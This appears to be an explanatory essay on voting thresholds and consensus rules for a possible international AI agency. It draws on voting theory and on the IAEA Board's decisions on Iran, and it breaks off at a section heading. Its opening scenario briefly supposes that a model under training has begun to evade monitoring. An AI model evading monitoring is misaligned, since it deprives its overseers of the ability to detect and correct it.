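# Supermajority and Consensus Rules as Checks on an International AI Agency

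## What voting rules can an international agency use?

An international organisation's voting rule sets how much agreement its members need before it can act. Most such organisations have a plenary of all member states and a smaller board that decides matters between plenary meetings, and the two often use different rules. Suppose an international AI agency's board must decide tonight whether to order a company to stop a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. The agency's inspectors think the model has begun to evade monitoring. Some board members find the evidence convincing, but others suspect that the governments behind the proposal want to cripple a rival's leading company, and nobody can settle the question before the vote.

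The board can go wrong in two ways. If the suspicion is correct that the halt order is a pretext, and the order passes, the board has made an abusive decision, meaning one that serves some members or officials by misusing the agency's powers against others. If the inspectors are correct and the order fails or passes a month late for lack of votes, the result is paralysis. Paralysis means that members fail to make a warranted decision, or to make it in time, because they cannot meet the threshold, which is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. Defeating an order that was a pretext is not paralysis, because a high threshold is meant to block such orders.

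### What an AI agency might vote on

An AI agency's powers could range from publishing reports to shutting down data centres. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), two academics involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, argued for an agency near the modest end. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting, and help governments build their own regulators, without licensing every model. The agency could still abuse these powers, for instance by setting a testing standard that favours one country's firms, but the harm would be limited. A stronger agency could inspect data centres, demand access to unreleased models, license large training runs, order a run to stop, or call on members to cut off a violator's supply of chips. Inspection alone would allow abuse, since an inspector who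 sees a company's code could pass it to a competitor.

No global body held such powers over frontier AI, the most capable models, in December 2026. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, but *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes their job as assessing evidence and building agreement. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risk. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (SESEC, 2026) lists its priorities as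 capacity building, matching AI suppliers with users, and supporting the UN, and does not include enforcement. According to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), China ratified the founding agreement in November and was still working to get the organisation running. The Council of Europe has adopted a legally binding AI treaty, but it places duties on the states that join and creates no board that could halt a developer's work.

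The UN Charter lets the Security Council issue binding orders once it finds a threat to international peace, and nothing in the Charter excludes a threat that comes from AI. But any of the five permanent members can veto such an order, and they include the United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office can also demand technical documents, require corrective measures and have a model taken off the market, and the rules cover foreign companies that supply Europe (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). These powers rest on control of access to European customers and give the Commission no authority to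 stop a training run in Texas or Shanghai. The Commission also uses them without a vote among governments on each case. A board of governments with binding power over frontier AI therefore has no track record, and evidence on how its voting rule would work has to come from other fields.

### Thresholds and ways of counting

Under a simple majority, a proposal passes if more members vote for it than against it. A supermajority is any threshold above half, most often two-thirds or three-quarters. Unanimity requires that every member vote in favour or, in a weaker version, that no member vote against. A blocking minority is the smallest group that can stop a proposal by withholding its support, and it shrinks as the threshold rises. On a board of 35, the size of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) board, 18 members can block a proposal that needs a majority of the whole board, 12 can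 block one that needs two-thirds of it, and a single member can block one that needs strict unanimity.

A treaty must specify both what fraction must vote yes and which members that fraction is based on. Many bodies count only members "present and voting", so abstentions do not affect the result. The UN General Assembly uses this method for important questions, which require a two-thirds majority. Other bodies require a simple majority or supermajority of all members, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting no.

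Suppose that the 35 members of the AI agency's board split over the halt order: 20 vote yes, 5 vote no and 10 abstain.

| Rule | What the order needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, present and voting | 13 of 25 votes | Passes |
| Two-thirds, present and voting | 17 of 25 votes | Passes |
| Simple majority of all members | 18 of 35 members | Passes |
| Two-thirds of all members | 24 of 35 members | Fails, 4 short |
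| Consensus | No formal objection | Fails if any of the 5 objects |

A two-thirds rule can measure support as a share of the votes cast or of all members, and the choice can change the result. If 20 members of a 35-member board vote yes, 5 vote no and 10 abstain, the proposal passes under the first rule, with 80% support, and fails under the second, with 57%. Many governments would have reason to abstain when one country accuses another, since they may doubt the evidence or depend on trade with both. If only yes and no votes count, opponents would need to increase their votes from 5 to 11 to defeat 20 supporters. If the threshold is a share of all members, they only need to persuade enough members to abstain.

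Counting only the votes cast also carries a risk, because a proposal can pass with little active support. Boards usually set a quorum, a minimum number of members who must attend, and members who attend and abstain normally count towards it. With a quorum of 18, a proposal could pass by two-thirds with 2 votes in favour, 1 against and 15 abstentions, though such a result would be very unusual. If the treaty instead requires two-thirds of all members, a halt order needs votes from at least 24 of the 35 governments, which makes it harder for a small group to use the agency against a rival while the others abstain.

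So far every member has had one vote. Under weighted voting, some members have more, usually in proportion to the money they pay in or the size of their economies. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey whose author relied partly on language models, gives the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as an example. Changes to IMF members' quotas need 85% of the votes, and the United States alone holds enough to block them. Weighting votes by computing power could reverse the result of the AI agency's halt vote, because five opponents that included the United States and China might well outvote the other twenty.

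A treaty can also combine two tests. A double majority rule requires two separate majorities, for example one among developed countries and one among developing countries, so that neither group can act without the other. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member governments meet, normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A substantive decision in the UN Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes and can be blocked by a permanent member's vote against it, but not by an abstention.

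### Consensus is not unanimity

Under consensus, members adopt a proposal without a vote if nobody formally objects. The agreement that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) uses this definition, and only objections from members present when the decision is taken count. Writers often treat consensus and unanimity as the same thing, and one determined member can stop a proposal under either. But strict unanimity requires every member's explicit agreement, while consensus allows a reluctant government to let a proposal pass by staying silent. A government may do so because it cares little about the matter, has won a concession elsewhere, or does not want to stand alone.

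In the halt case, the ten abstainers would defeat the order under strict unanimity but would not prevent a consensus. Only the five opponents could do that, and each would have to decide whether to object openly. Some might let the order through if the sponsors shortened it or agreed to an outside review of the evidence. A drawback of consensus is that it leaves no tally, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether all 35 governments wanted a decision or 15 of them merely tolerated it.

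Two organisations can both describe themselves as working by consensus and give a lone objector very different power, depending on what their boards may do when consensus fails. If the board may then vote, opponents of a proposal have reason to bargain because they may lose. If it may not, a single objection blocks the proposal, so the sponsors have to bargain. The IMF's Executive Board seldom votes, as Forethought notes, but its members know how many votes each of them would cast.

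Requiring unanimity can also obstruct the founding of an agency. Chesterman and Hall thought a coalition of willing states should start an AI agency, and warned that "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis". Starting with a coalition avoids a veto at the founding, but it leaves open whether states outside the coalition, possibly including those with the largest AI companies, would obey the agency's orders.

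### What happens when nobody wins

The default outcome is what happens if the members cannot reach the threshold. For the halt order, the default is that training continues, so a high threshold protects the company. Members who fear an abusive decision have good reason to want a high threshold.

If large training runs instead need a licence, which the board grants by two-thirds of all members, the default is that a run does not start. Twelve members can block it by withholding their support, whether they fear the model or envy the company, and under consensus a single objector can do the same. The high threshold that protected a company from an abusive halt order can then be used to obstruct it. High thresholds favour the default outcome, so whether they guard against abuse depends on what that outcome is.

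Under a reverse rule, a measure takes effect unless enough members vote to stop it, whereas an ordinary rule requires enough members to vote for it. Suppose the agency's director can halt a training run at once, and the order stands unless two-thirds of all members vote to cancel it. With opinions as before, the 5 opponents would need 24 votes to cancel the order but would have only 15 even if all 10 neutral members joined them. The order would stand, even though it failed under the ordinary two-thirds rule. But an abusive order would also stand if only 20 members recognized the abuse and voted to cancel it. The strongest reverse rule is negative consensus, under which a measure takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it, so a single supporter is enough for it to pass. The WTO uses this rule to adopt rulings in trade disputes.

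Defaults and thresholds can also change with time. A halt order might lapse after thirty days unless the board renews it, which would let the agency act immediately but require supporters of the halt to find the votes to extend it. Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, used a threshold that fell with time. According to Forethought, important decisions under its interim agreements needed the votes of the United States plus another 12.5% of the total, which required at least some European support. After 60 days the extra share dropped to 8.5%, which the United States could reach without European votes, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it permanently.

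### From unanimity towards majority voting

The earliest international organisations worked by unanimity, because governments held that nobody could bind a sovereign state against its will. According to Forethought, which draws on scholarship from 1980, the technical unions of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries were the first to move to majority voting. Their tasks were narrow, and the experts who attended accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did. After the First World War the League of Nations kept unanimity for most questions, while the International Labour Organization adopted majority rule and some commodity organisations began to weight votes by imports and exports. At the end of the Second World War, the founders of the IMF and the World Bank chose weighted votes, and most of the UN system adopted majority voting, with a veto for the permanent members of the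 Security Council. In the 1960s and 1970s developing countries opposed weighted voting and formed voting blocs. NATO still requires all its members to agree, and EU governments keep a veto over taxation and most foreign policy. The WTO's founding agreement allows votes on most matters, but its members decide almost everything by consensus.

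## How high should a voting threshold be in theory?

Governments that gave up unanimity accepted that others might outvote them in return for an organisation that could make decisions. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock modelled this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), chiefly in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They asked which threshold a self-interested person would choose before knowing what the group would vote on.

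### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The person in the model faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm he expects from decisions that others make against his interests. They are highest when any single member can act for the group, fall as the threshold rises, and reach zero at unanimity, because he can then block anything that would hurt him. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of the deals that members fail to make. These rise with the threshold. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs.

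Decision-making costs rise slowly at first and then very steeply as the voting threshold increases. If a proposal needs 18 votes on a board of 35 and one member demands an outrageous concession, the sponsors can turn to somebody else. If it needs 34, they can do without only one member, and if it needs 35, they need everyone. Each member can then block the proposal, and so has an incentive to hold out for concessions. Buchanan and Tullock thought that a large group would normally find it almost impossible to agree under a unanimity rule. At the other extreme, they noted in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that letting one person make every decision is the least costly arrangement if nobody minds what that person decides.

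One organisation should therefore use several thresholds. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on near-unanimity where a decision could take away property or established rights, and to accept much less for ordinary public services. By this reasoning, an AI agency might need far more votes to make a company hand over a model's code than to publish a testing standard. Buchanan and Tullock found nothing special about simple majority, and remarked that 51% did not seem much better than 49%. They also allowed for cases in which no threshold brings the combined cost below the harm that people suffer without collective action. In such cases, the members should not give the organisation the power.

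Members can also safely accept a lower threshold if decisions must apply to everyone alike, because a majority then has less scope to target a minority. For example, a safety requirement for every training run above a certain size is harder to abuse than an order that names one company.

The model has a serious weakness when the members are governments. Buchanan and Tullock assumed that nobody could predict which side he would be on, and they conceded that their analysis has little relevance where lasting coalitions are predictable and one of them dominates when the rules are written. They describe a similar case in *The Rule of Unanimity*, where an oil driller with more modern equipment than his neighbours may want a collective limit on drilling, but only a unanimity requirement would free him from the fear of what the others might impose. The United States and China are in much the same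 position in AI, and they know it before anyone drafts a charter.

### When simple majority is enough

The political scientist Douglas Rae argued for simple majority in 1969, and Michael Taylor proved the general result the same year. They looked for the rule under which a member who does not know how he will vote in future would least often see a proposal he opposes pass or one he supports fail. Under simple majority the larger side always wins, so a member picked at random is more likely to be on the winning side than the losing one. Under a two-thirds rule, 20 supporters can lose to 15 opponents. If 35 members each support a proposal with probability one half, a given member gets the result he wants about 57% of the time with a threshold of 18, and about 51% with a threshold of 24.

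This argument treats both disappointments as equally bad, and the answer changes if they are not. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2003) gives a formula for the unequal case. If each opponent loses L when a proposal passes and each supporter gains G, the total gain is at least as large as the total loss when the share of supporters is at least L / (L + G). When L and G are equal, this threshold is one half, which is the Rae-Taylor result. If opponents lose twice as much as supporters gain, the threshold is two-thirds, or 24 of 35 members. If they lose three times as much, it is three-quarters, or 27 members. Unanimity is best only when supporters gain almost nothing compared with what opponents lose.

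If supporters gain more than opponents lose, the formula gives a threshold below half. Maggi and Morelli set such rules aside, because two equal groups could go on reversing each other's decisions for ever. (The worry has less force for a one-off emergency halt that lapses after a month.)

Real governments differ in how much they stand to gain or lose from a decision, and counting each government equally ignores those differences. *Voting Squared*, a paper on how to count the strength of voters' preferences, warns that unconstrained majority rule can systematically move wealth from a minority to the majority. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argued that every major voting system now in use is unsatisfactory, because it is hard to allow efficient decisions while protecting members' legitimate interests. They proposed quadratic voting, in which members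 buy votes at a total price equal to the square of the number bought, so ten votes cost a hundred times as much as one. A government that cared about a matter could then outbid several indifferent ones, but each extra vote would cost it more than the last. They doubted that any organisation would adopt the system soon.

Posner and Sykes also predicted, in Forethought's summary, that groups of similar states will choose lower thresholds because their members seldom want opposite things. They predicted the same for groups of patient states, since a government that puts a high value on the future can accept losing a vote today if it expects to win others later. They thought that richer states tend to be more patient. The members of a worldwide AI agency would differ widely, since a handful would have leading AI companies to protect while most would have none.

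### How often could the board act?

In 1971, the sociologist James Coleman defined "the power of a collectivity to act" as the share of all possible yes/no splits in which a proposal passes. A board of 35 can split in about 34 billion ways if nobody abstains. Exactly half of those splits have at least 18 yes votes. Only 2% have 24 or more, less than 0.1% have 27 or more, and just one has all 35.

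The number of members matters as well as the fraction required. Two-thirds of a nine-member board is six votes, and about 25% of the possible yes-no splits have at least six votes in favor. This percentage is Coleman's measure, and it falls to 2% if the agency grows from nine members to 35 and keeps the two-thirds rule.

Coleman's measure is useful for comparing one rule with another, and researchers have used it that way on the EU's successive treaties. The 2% is not a forecast, because the measure in effect assumes that members vote by coin toss, whereas sponsors count votes beforehand and rarely bring a proposal that will lose. The measure also ignores the quality of proposals. A rule that blocks 98% of splits obstructs good and bad proposals alike, and estimating how often it blocks good ones or passes bad ones requires some assumption about who votes for what.

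### Two blocs on a board of 35

Suppose first that a proposal is unwarranted, such as a halt order meant to cripple a rival. Fifteen governments vote yes as a bloc, whatever the evidence. The other 20 judge independently, and each has a 30% chance of voting yes because it is mistaken or persuadable, so on average six of them vote yes. If the threshold is 18, the bloc needs only three of their votes, and the proposal passes about 96% of the time. If the threshold is 24, the bloc needs nine, which is well above the average, and the proposal passes about 11% of the time.

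With a threshold of 18 votes, nearly all of the danger comes from the bloc. If all 35 governments judged independently and each voted yes with probability 0.3, the same proposal would reach 18 votes less than 1% of the time.

If a hostile bloc of 12 always rejects a warranted proposal, only 23 votes remain, so the sponsors can never reach 24, however strong the evidence is. At lower thresholds, the chance of success depends on the other 23 governments. If each of them votes yes with probability 0.9, the two cases compare as follows.

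| Votes needed | Unwarranted proposal passes | Warranted proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 96% | 98% |
| 20 | 76% | 81% |
| 22 | 39% | 32% |
| 23 | 23% | 9% |
| 24 | 11% | 0% |

The two columns fall almost together as the threshold rises. With blocs of this size, a higher threshold does very little to separate good proposals from bad ones, and mostly makes the board act less often. If good and bad proposals are equally common, and passing a bad one does as much harm as missing a good one, the best threshold is 20 votes, but the expected harm is still less than 5% lower than on a board that never acts. If passing a bad proposal is three times as harmful as missing a good one, it is best never to act, which was Buchanan and Tullock's case for withholding a power altogether. If missing a good proposal is three times as harmful as passing a bad one, the best threshold of at least a simple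 majority is 18 votes.

Whether members judge independently matters far more than the threshold. If there were no blocs, and each member supported bad proposals with probability 0.3 and good ones with probability 0.9, the board would reach the right result more than 99% of the time with a threshold of either 18 or 24 votes.

The protection at 24 votes also depends on the 20 uncommitted governments deciding independently. If they vote in four groups of five, each following a regional leader, the 15 sponsors need to win over only two groups. The unwarranted proposal then passes about 35% of the time instead of 11%. A two-thirds threshold therefore gives less protection than it appears to if members follow a neighbour or a patron.

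### Unanimity when members vote strategically

Unlike the high thresholds discussed so far, a unanimity rule can fail to reduce wrongful decisions, as Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998. They studied juries, but their reasoning applies to any group whose members want the correct decision and have each seen different evidence.

Under unanimity, a board member may vote for a halt order even if her own evidence suggests that it is unwarranted. Her vote affects the result only if the other 34 members all vote yes, since otherwise the order fails anyway, so she reasons as if they had. Thirty-four yes votes would be strong evidence that the order is warranted and that she has been misled. But every doubtful member can reason in the same way. Their yes votes then carry little information, and the order can pass although many of them privately saw reasons to reject it.

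The effect is large on a board of 35. Suppose that each member's evidence is correct 70% of the time, that warranted and unwarranted orders are equally common, and that both errors are equally bad. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model then gives these error rates:

| Votes needed | Unwarranted order passes | Warranted order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 24 | 2.5% | 5% |
| 35 | 22% | 47% |

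Under unanimity, a member whose evidence points against the order votes for it about 94% of the time. The remaining 6% is enough to block many warranted orders, because a single no vote defeats an order. If members voted according to their own evidence, unanimity would block almost every order, warranted or not. Feddersen and Pesendorfer also found that as the group grows, the chances of approving an unwarranted order and of blocking a warranted one both shrink towards zero under any fixed fraction short of unanimity, but neither does under unanimity.

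It is doubtful that this result applies fully to governments. The members in the model share an aim and cannot pool what they know before they vote. If they could pool it honestly, everyone would vote on the same evidence and the problem would disappear. A government that wants to protect its own company has no reason to infer anything from other governments' votes, and will vote no regardless. The result is most relevant to technical panels whose members do want the same thing. Laboratory experiments have since tested whether people vote this way. Under consensus, a member who has doubts but stays silent may hide her evidence as much as if she had voted yes.

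### Delay and decisions that cannot be undone

Sponsors can usually try again after a failed vote. Suppose that the board meets monthly and that each attempt has the same chance of success. With the hostile bloc of 12, a warranted proposal that needed 18 votes would pass at the first or second meeting. It would take about three meetings on average at a threshold of 22, and about eleven at 23. Requiring that one extra vote would thus add about eight months to the average delay, which corresponds to the steep end of Buchanan and Tullock's second curve.

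Repeated votes also weaken the protection against abuse. An unwarranted proposal that has an 11% chance of passing under a 24-vote threshold has about a 76% chance of passing at least once in twelve monthly attempts. That figure is surely too high, since governments that have rejected a proposal will usually reject it again. But pressure and side deals also accumulate, so a charter that relies on a high threshold has good reason to limit how soon sponsors can reintroduce a defeated proposal.

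The threshold should be lower when delay would be harmful and members can correct a mistake afterwards. A company loses a month and some money if the board wrongly halts its training run for thirty days, but the loss is permanent if the board wrongly orders it to delete the model. Under Maggi and Morelli's formula, 18 votes are enough for a short halt if opponents would lose as much as supporters would gain, whereas a deletion order should need 27 if opponents would lose three times what supporters would gain.

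Inaction can have irreversible effects too. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, nobody can recall every copy. A high threshold for stopping publication makes it harder for the board to prevent this. The case for caution therefore supports a low threshold for a temporary stop and a high one for a permanent penalty.

### When outvoted states can refuse

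The analysis so far assumes that members obey the result. Domestic voters usually must, but an international agency has no police force to make a government comply. In a 2006 paper in the *American Economic Review*, Maggi and Morelli built a model around this problem.

In the model, governments face a long series of joint decisions, and each joint action works only if every member takes part. A government that has lost a vote compares what it would save by disobeying with the future benefits of cooperation that it would lose. The comparison depends on its discount factor, the weight it gives to the next decision relative to the present one. Suppose disobeying saves it 10 units now and cooperation brings it 1 unit per decision on average. Future cooperation is then worth 19 units at a discount factor of 0.95, so the government obeys, but only 9 units at a discount factor of 0.9, so it disobeys.

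Maggi and Morelli found that above a critical discount factor, members should use the threshold that best suits their gains and losses, which is usually some form of majority. Below it, only unanimity works, because a government that voted for an action has no reason to sabotage it. A threshold between these two is never best. Raising the threshold from 18 to 24 makes a given government less likely to be outvoted, but does not reduce the loss it avoids by disobeying when it is. In this model, a two-thirds rule does not solve the problem of disobedience, though it may be a sensible guard against abuse.

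Majority voting is easier to sustain where governments are stable and the organisation makes decisions often, since each member then has more future cooperation to lose. It is also easier where members have similar interests and where the winners can compensate the losers. Members may also do best to use unanimity for high-stakes matters and majority voting for technical ones, because the temptation to disobey grows with the stakes. This could explain why the EU keeps national vetoes in foreign policy. Majority voting may therefore be hard to sustain for an AI agency's most important orders, which would be rare and would demand large sacrifices from the states that lost the vote.

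If some members can usefully act without the others, the alternative to majority rule is a coalition of the willing, in which only the members who voted yes take part. This may work for sharing test results, but a halt order fails if the one government with jurisdiction over the company refuses to enforce it.

A right to leave also limits abuse, because a majority that exploits its members may lose them. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans compared organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that withdrawal clauses are more common where decisions do not require unanimity. They interpret the right to leave as insurance for weak states, which might otherwise refuse to join a body that could outvote them. But the same right lets a state escape a justified order, and the threat to leave is most powerful when it comes from a state whose departure would make the agency pointless.

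Maggi and Morelli treated all members as equals, but they expected that in a model with unequal members, the powerful ones would often get a veto because they have less to lose if cooperation breaks down. *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) later presented a model of unequal, impatient states in which unequal voting weights are best. An agency that gave the United States and China no special votes would need to give them another reason to obey, such as losing access to chips or to other members' markets if they refused an order.

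## How does the IAEA Board decide when consensus fails?

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, the American representative to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international agency in which no great power, including the United States, could veto its own punishment. The plan failed, and a decade later governments settled for a more modest organisation, the IAEA. Its Board of Governors has 35 members, investigates states that may be hiding dangerous work, and votes when its members cannot agree. This makes it a close parallel to the AI agency's board in the halt case.

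### The 1946 dispute over the veto

Baruch wanted an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license the rest. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for swift and certain penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. The UN Charter allowed such punishment only if all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed. Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main argument was that a state that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate.

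Five days later, the Soviet representative responded with a proposal for a treaty banning atomic weapons, under which states would destroy their stocks within three months, according to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). He stressed unanimity but did not directly address the veto. By December the veto had become the main dispute. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, described it as the only major item on which the members diverged when they adopted the Commission's report, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

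Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, set out his case more fully in February 1947, at the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). He agreed that violators should be punished, but argued that the Security Council should do it under the Charter's existing rules. Dropping great-power unanimity, he said, would mean assuming that the great powers were likely violators, and would make them more suspicious of one another. He also accused the Americans of seeking a monopoly of atomic energy. But he accepted majority voting inside the inspection body. Kihss reported that at the December meeting Gromyko had called it "indisputable" that such a body should be able to decide by majority in appropriate cases.

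A compromise on the veto probably would not have saved the plan. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that the two sides also disagreed about sequence. The Americans wanted international controls before they reduced their arsenal, and the Soviets wanted a ban on the bomb first. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet documents show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.

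The IAEA, founded in 1957, has a division of labour close to Gromyko's. Its Board decides by majority whether a state has broken its obligations, but only the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, can impose sanctions that bind every state.

### What the Board's rules require

Under the IAEA Statute, each of the Board's 35 members has one vote, and at least 24 members must attend. Setting the amount of the budget requires two-thirds of the members present and voting, while almost everything else requires a simple majority of them. The Board can also decide, by simple majority, to require two-thirds for other kinds of question.

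The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* also require a two-thirds majority to appoint the Director General, who heads the agency; to amend or suspend the rules; and to reopen a proposal within four months of the Board's adopting or rejecting it. A tie defeats a proposal. The four-month rule partly addresses the problem of repeated attempts, since sponsors who lose a vote in March would need a two-thirds majority to reopen the proposal in June.

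The Board needs only a simple majority to find that a state has broken its safeguards obligations or to report that state to the Security Council. Some accounts wrongly state that most of the Board's substantive decisions need a two-thirds majority, and LLMpedia, an online encyclopedia written by language models, includes safeguards decisions among them. The mistake may come from the rules of the General Conference, the IAEA's plenary, which needs two-thirds to decide financial questions, amend the Statute or suspend a member's rights.

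The Board needs more agreement to set a budget than to accuse a government of breaking a treaty. One likely reason is that every member has to pay its share of the budget, whereas an accusation has limited direct effects. The Board can cut off the agency's technical assistance and ask for the return of materials the agency has supplied, but it cannot fine a state or close a reactor. An AI agency's halt order would be much more coercive than anything the IAEA Board can order by simple majority.

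States that feared an abusive majority in the 1950s paid more attention to who would sit on the Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates 13 members for their advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 by region. This arrangement lets the leading nuclear states stay on the Board year after year without giving any of them a veto. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces how negotiators arrived at it. Burma warned that a few countries might gain a monopoly, and India's delegate feared "a colonial situation" in the atomic age if industrial states dominated the Board. The first draft gave the Board 16 seats, the negotiators settled on 23, and later amendments raised the number to 35.

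The General Conference agreed in 1999 to expand the Board again, but that amendment had not taken effect as of 2026. Changing the Statute requires two-thirds of the votes cast in the General Conference and then ratification by two-thirds of all members, so a government that does not ratify counts against the change.

### Deciding without a vote

The Board usually tries to avoid voting. Diplomats call this habit the "Vienna spirit", and the Board's voting rules do not mention it. Sponsors typically show a draft to other governments and the regional groups, revise it to meet objections, and bring it to the Board once they expect nobody to object. The chair then declares it adopted. The Board normally meets in private, and sponsors can withdraw a draft any time before voting begins, so they can abandon a failed negotiation without a recorded defeat.

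A resolution's sponsors can call a vote if consensus fails, so outnumbered opponents can at best get weaker wording in return for not objecting. The sponsors have reason to accept this offer, because the accused state will find it harder to dismiss a text that its friends let through. Iran's mission used the lack of consensus against a resolution in September 2026, when its first complaint was that the Board had "nonconsensually adopted" it.

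The accused state often gains most from avoiding a vote, since it gets a milder text and more time. Governments with ties to both sides also gain, because they don't have to choose between them. The agency's staff have an interest in consensus because inspectors rely on cooperation from the states they inspect and do not want to appear to work for one bloc. Sponsors who want strong language quickly stand to lose the most when a vote is avoided.

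The decline of the Vienna spirit is hard to date precisely. Rauf (2024), in *Is the IAEA Board up to the job*, recalled that politicisation was well under way when he joined the agency in March 2002, mainly over Iraq, and that disputes over the Middle East had caused some of it earlier. He thought it worsened after Iran's undeclared enrichment work came to light in August 2002. Even so, the Board adopted its resolutions on Iran without a vote from 2003 until August 2005. Consensus had also failed earlier, when the Board voted on North Korea's non-compliance in 1993. In 2024 the United States rejected a claim that the Board had always developed new safeguards approaches by consensus.

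Rauf also described how powerful states put pressure on other members. He wrote that one government recalled and dismissed its ambassador, who was then chairing the Board, after its delegation abstained on a safeguards resolution rather than supporting it. Several other ambassadors told him they faced career-ending threats over a different vote. This is one former official's account, and it names no countries. But if it is accurate, a vote count can overstate how many governments judged the evidence independently. The Board uses secret ballots only for elections and votes on everything else by show of hands or roll call, so a powerful state can check how the members it pressured voted.

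### The votes on Iran

The Board first voted on Iran on 24 September 2005. It found, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, that Iran's breaches amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement (Iran Watch, *IAEA*, 2005). Venezuela voted against, and Russia and China abstained. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, said that day that "the international community sent a message to Iran" (IAEA, *Transcript of the Director General's Press Statement on Iran*, 2005), although 13 of the 35 members had not supported the resolution.

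In February 2006 the Board voted 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and this time Russia and China voted in favour. The Security Council then required Iran to halt some nuclear activities and imposed sanctions when it refused, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts.

Support for resolutions on Iran stayed fairly high for years. The Hindu's *IAEA censures Iran; asks to halt uranium enrichment* (2009) reported that 25 members backed a censure in November 2009, and Crisis Group counted 26 in favour and 2 against in November 2022. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* reported that support fell to 20 in June 2024, with Russia and China opposed and 12 members abstaining. These totals are an imperfect guide to changing opinion because the elected members rotate and the resolutions differed.

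On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, over uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites and that Iran had failed for years to explain. Kumasi.city's *IAEA Board Condemns Iran For Nuclear Non-Compliance* gives the vote as 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions, and names Russia, China and Burkina Faso as the opponents. The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026, but Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Reuters, 2026) and the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026) both date it to June 2025.

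Three more resolutions followed. The first, on 20 November 2025, mainly renewed and adjusted the agency's mandate to report on Iran's programme (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding answers and access from Iran*). It also demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium and bombed sites. In June 2026 the Board repeated the demand for information and access. On 9 September it reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, almost 15 months after the finding. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance but sets no deadline.

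| Date | Decision | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Non-compliance finding | 22 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| June 2025 | Non-compliance finding | 19 | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| November 2025 | Demand for information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Demand for information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
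| September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 14 |

All six resolutions would have passed even if every abstainer had voted no, but only the 2006 report had the support of two-thirds of all 35 members.

The rows from 2025 and 2026 add up to less than 35 because some members did not vote. A state that owes the IAEA two years' contributions loses its vote unless the General Conference makes an exception. The Associated Press reported that one member could not vote in June 2026 for this reason, and Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution* identified that member as, reportedly, Venezuela. UNB's *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to Security Council* noted that one member also lost its vote over arrears in September. One more vote against would not have changed either result, but on a closely divided board, the outcome could depend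 on whether arrears keep an accused state's ally from voting.

The 2006 and 2026 reports went to the same Security Council under the same rules, but are likely to have very different effects. Russia and China supported the first and opposed the second, and either can veto new measures. Murphy judged that the Council was unlikely to take concrete action in 2026. As NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, pointed out, the 2026 report imposes no sanctions by itself and authorises no military action. A simple majority on the Board was enough to accuse Iran, but it could not override the Security Council veto, which Gromyko defended in 1947.

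### Enforcement or politics?

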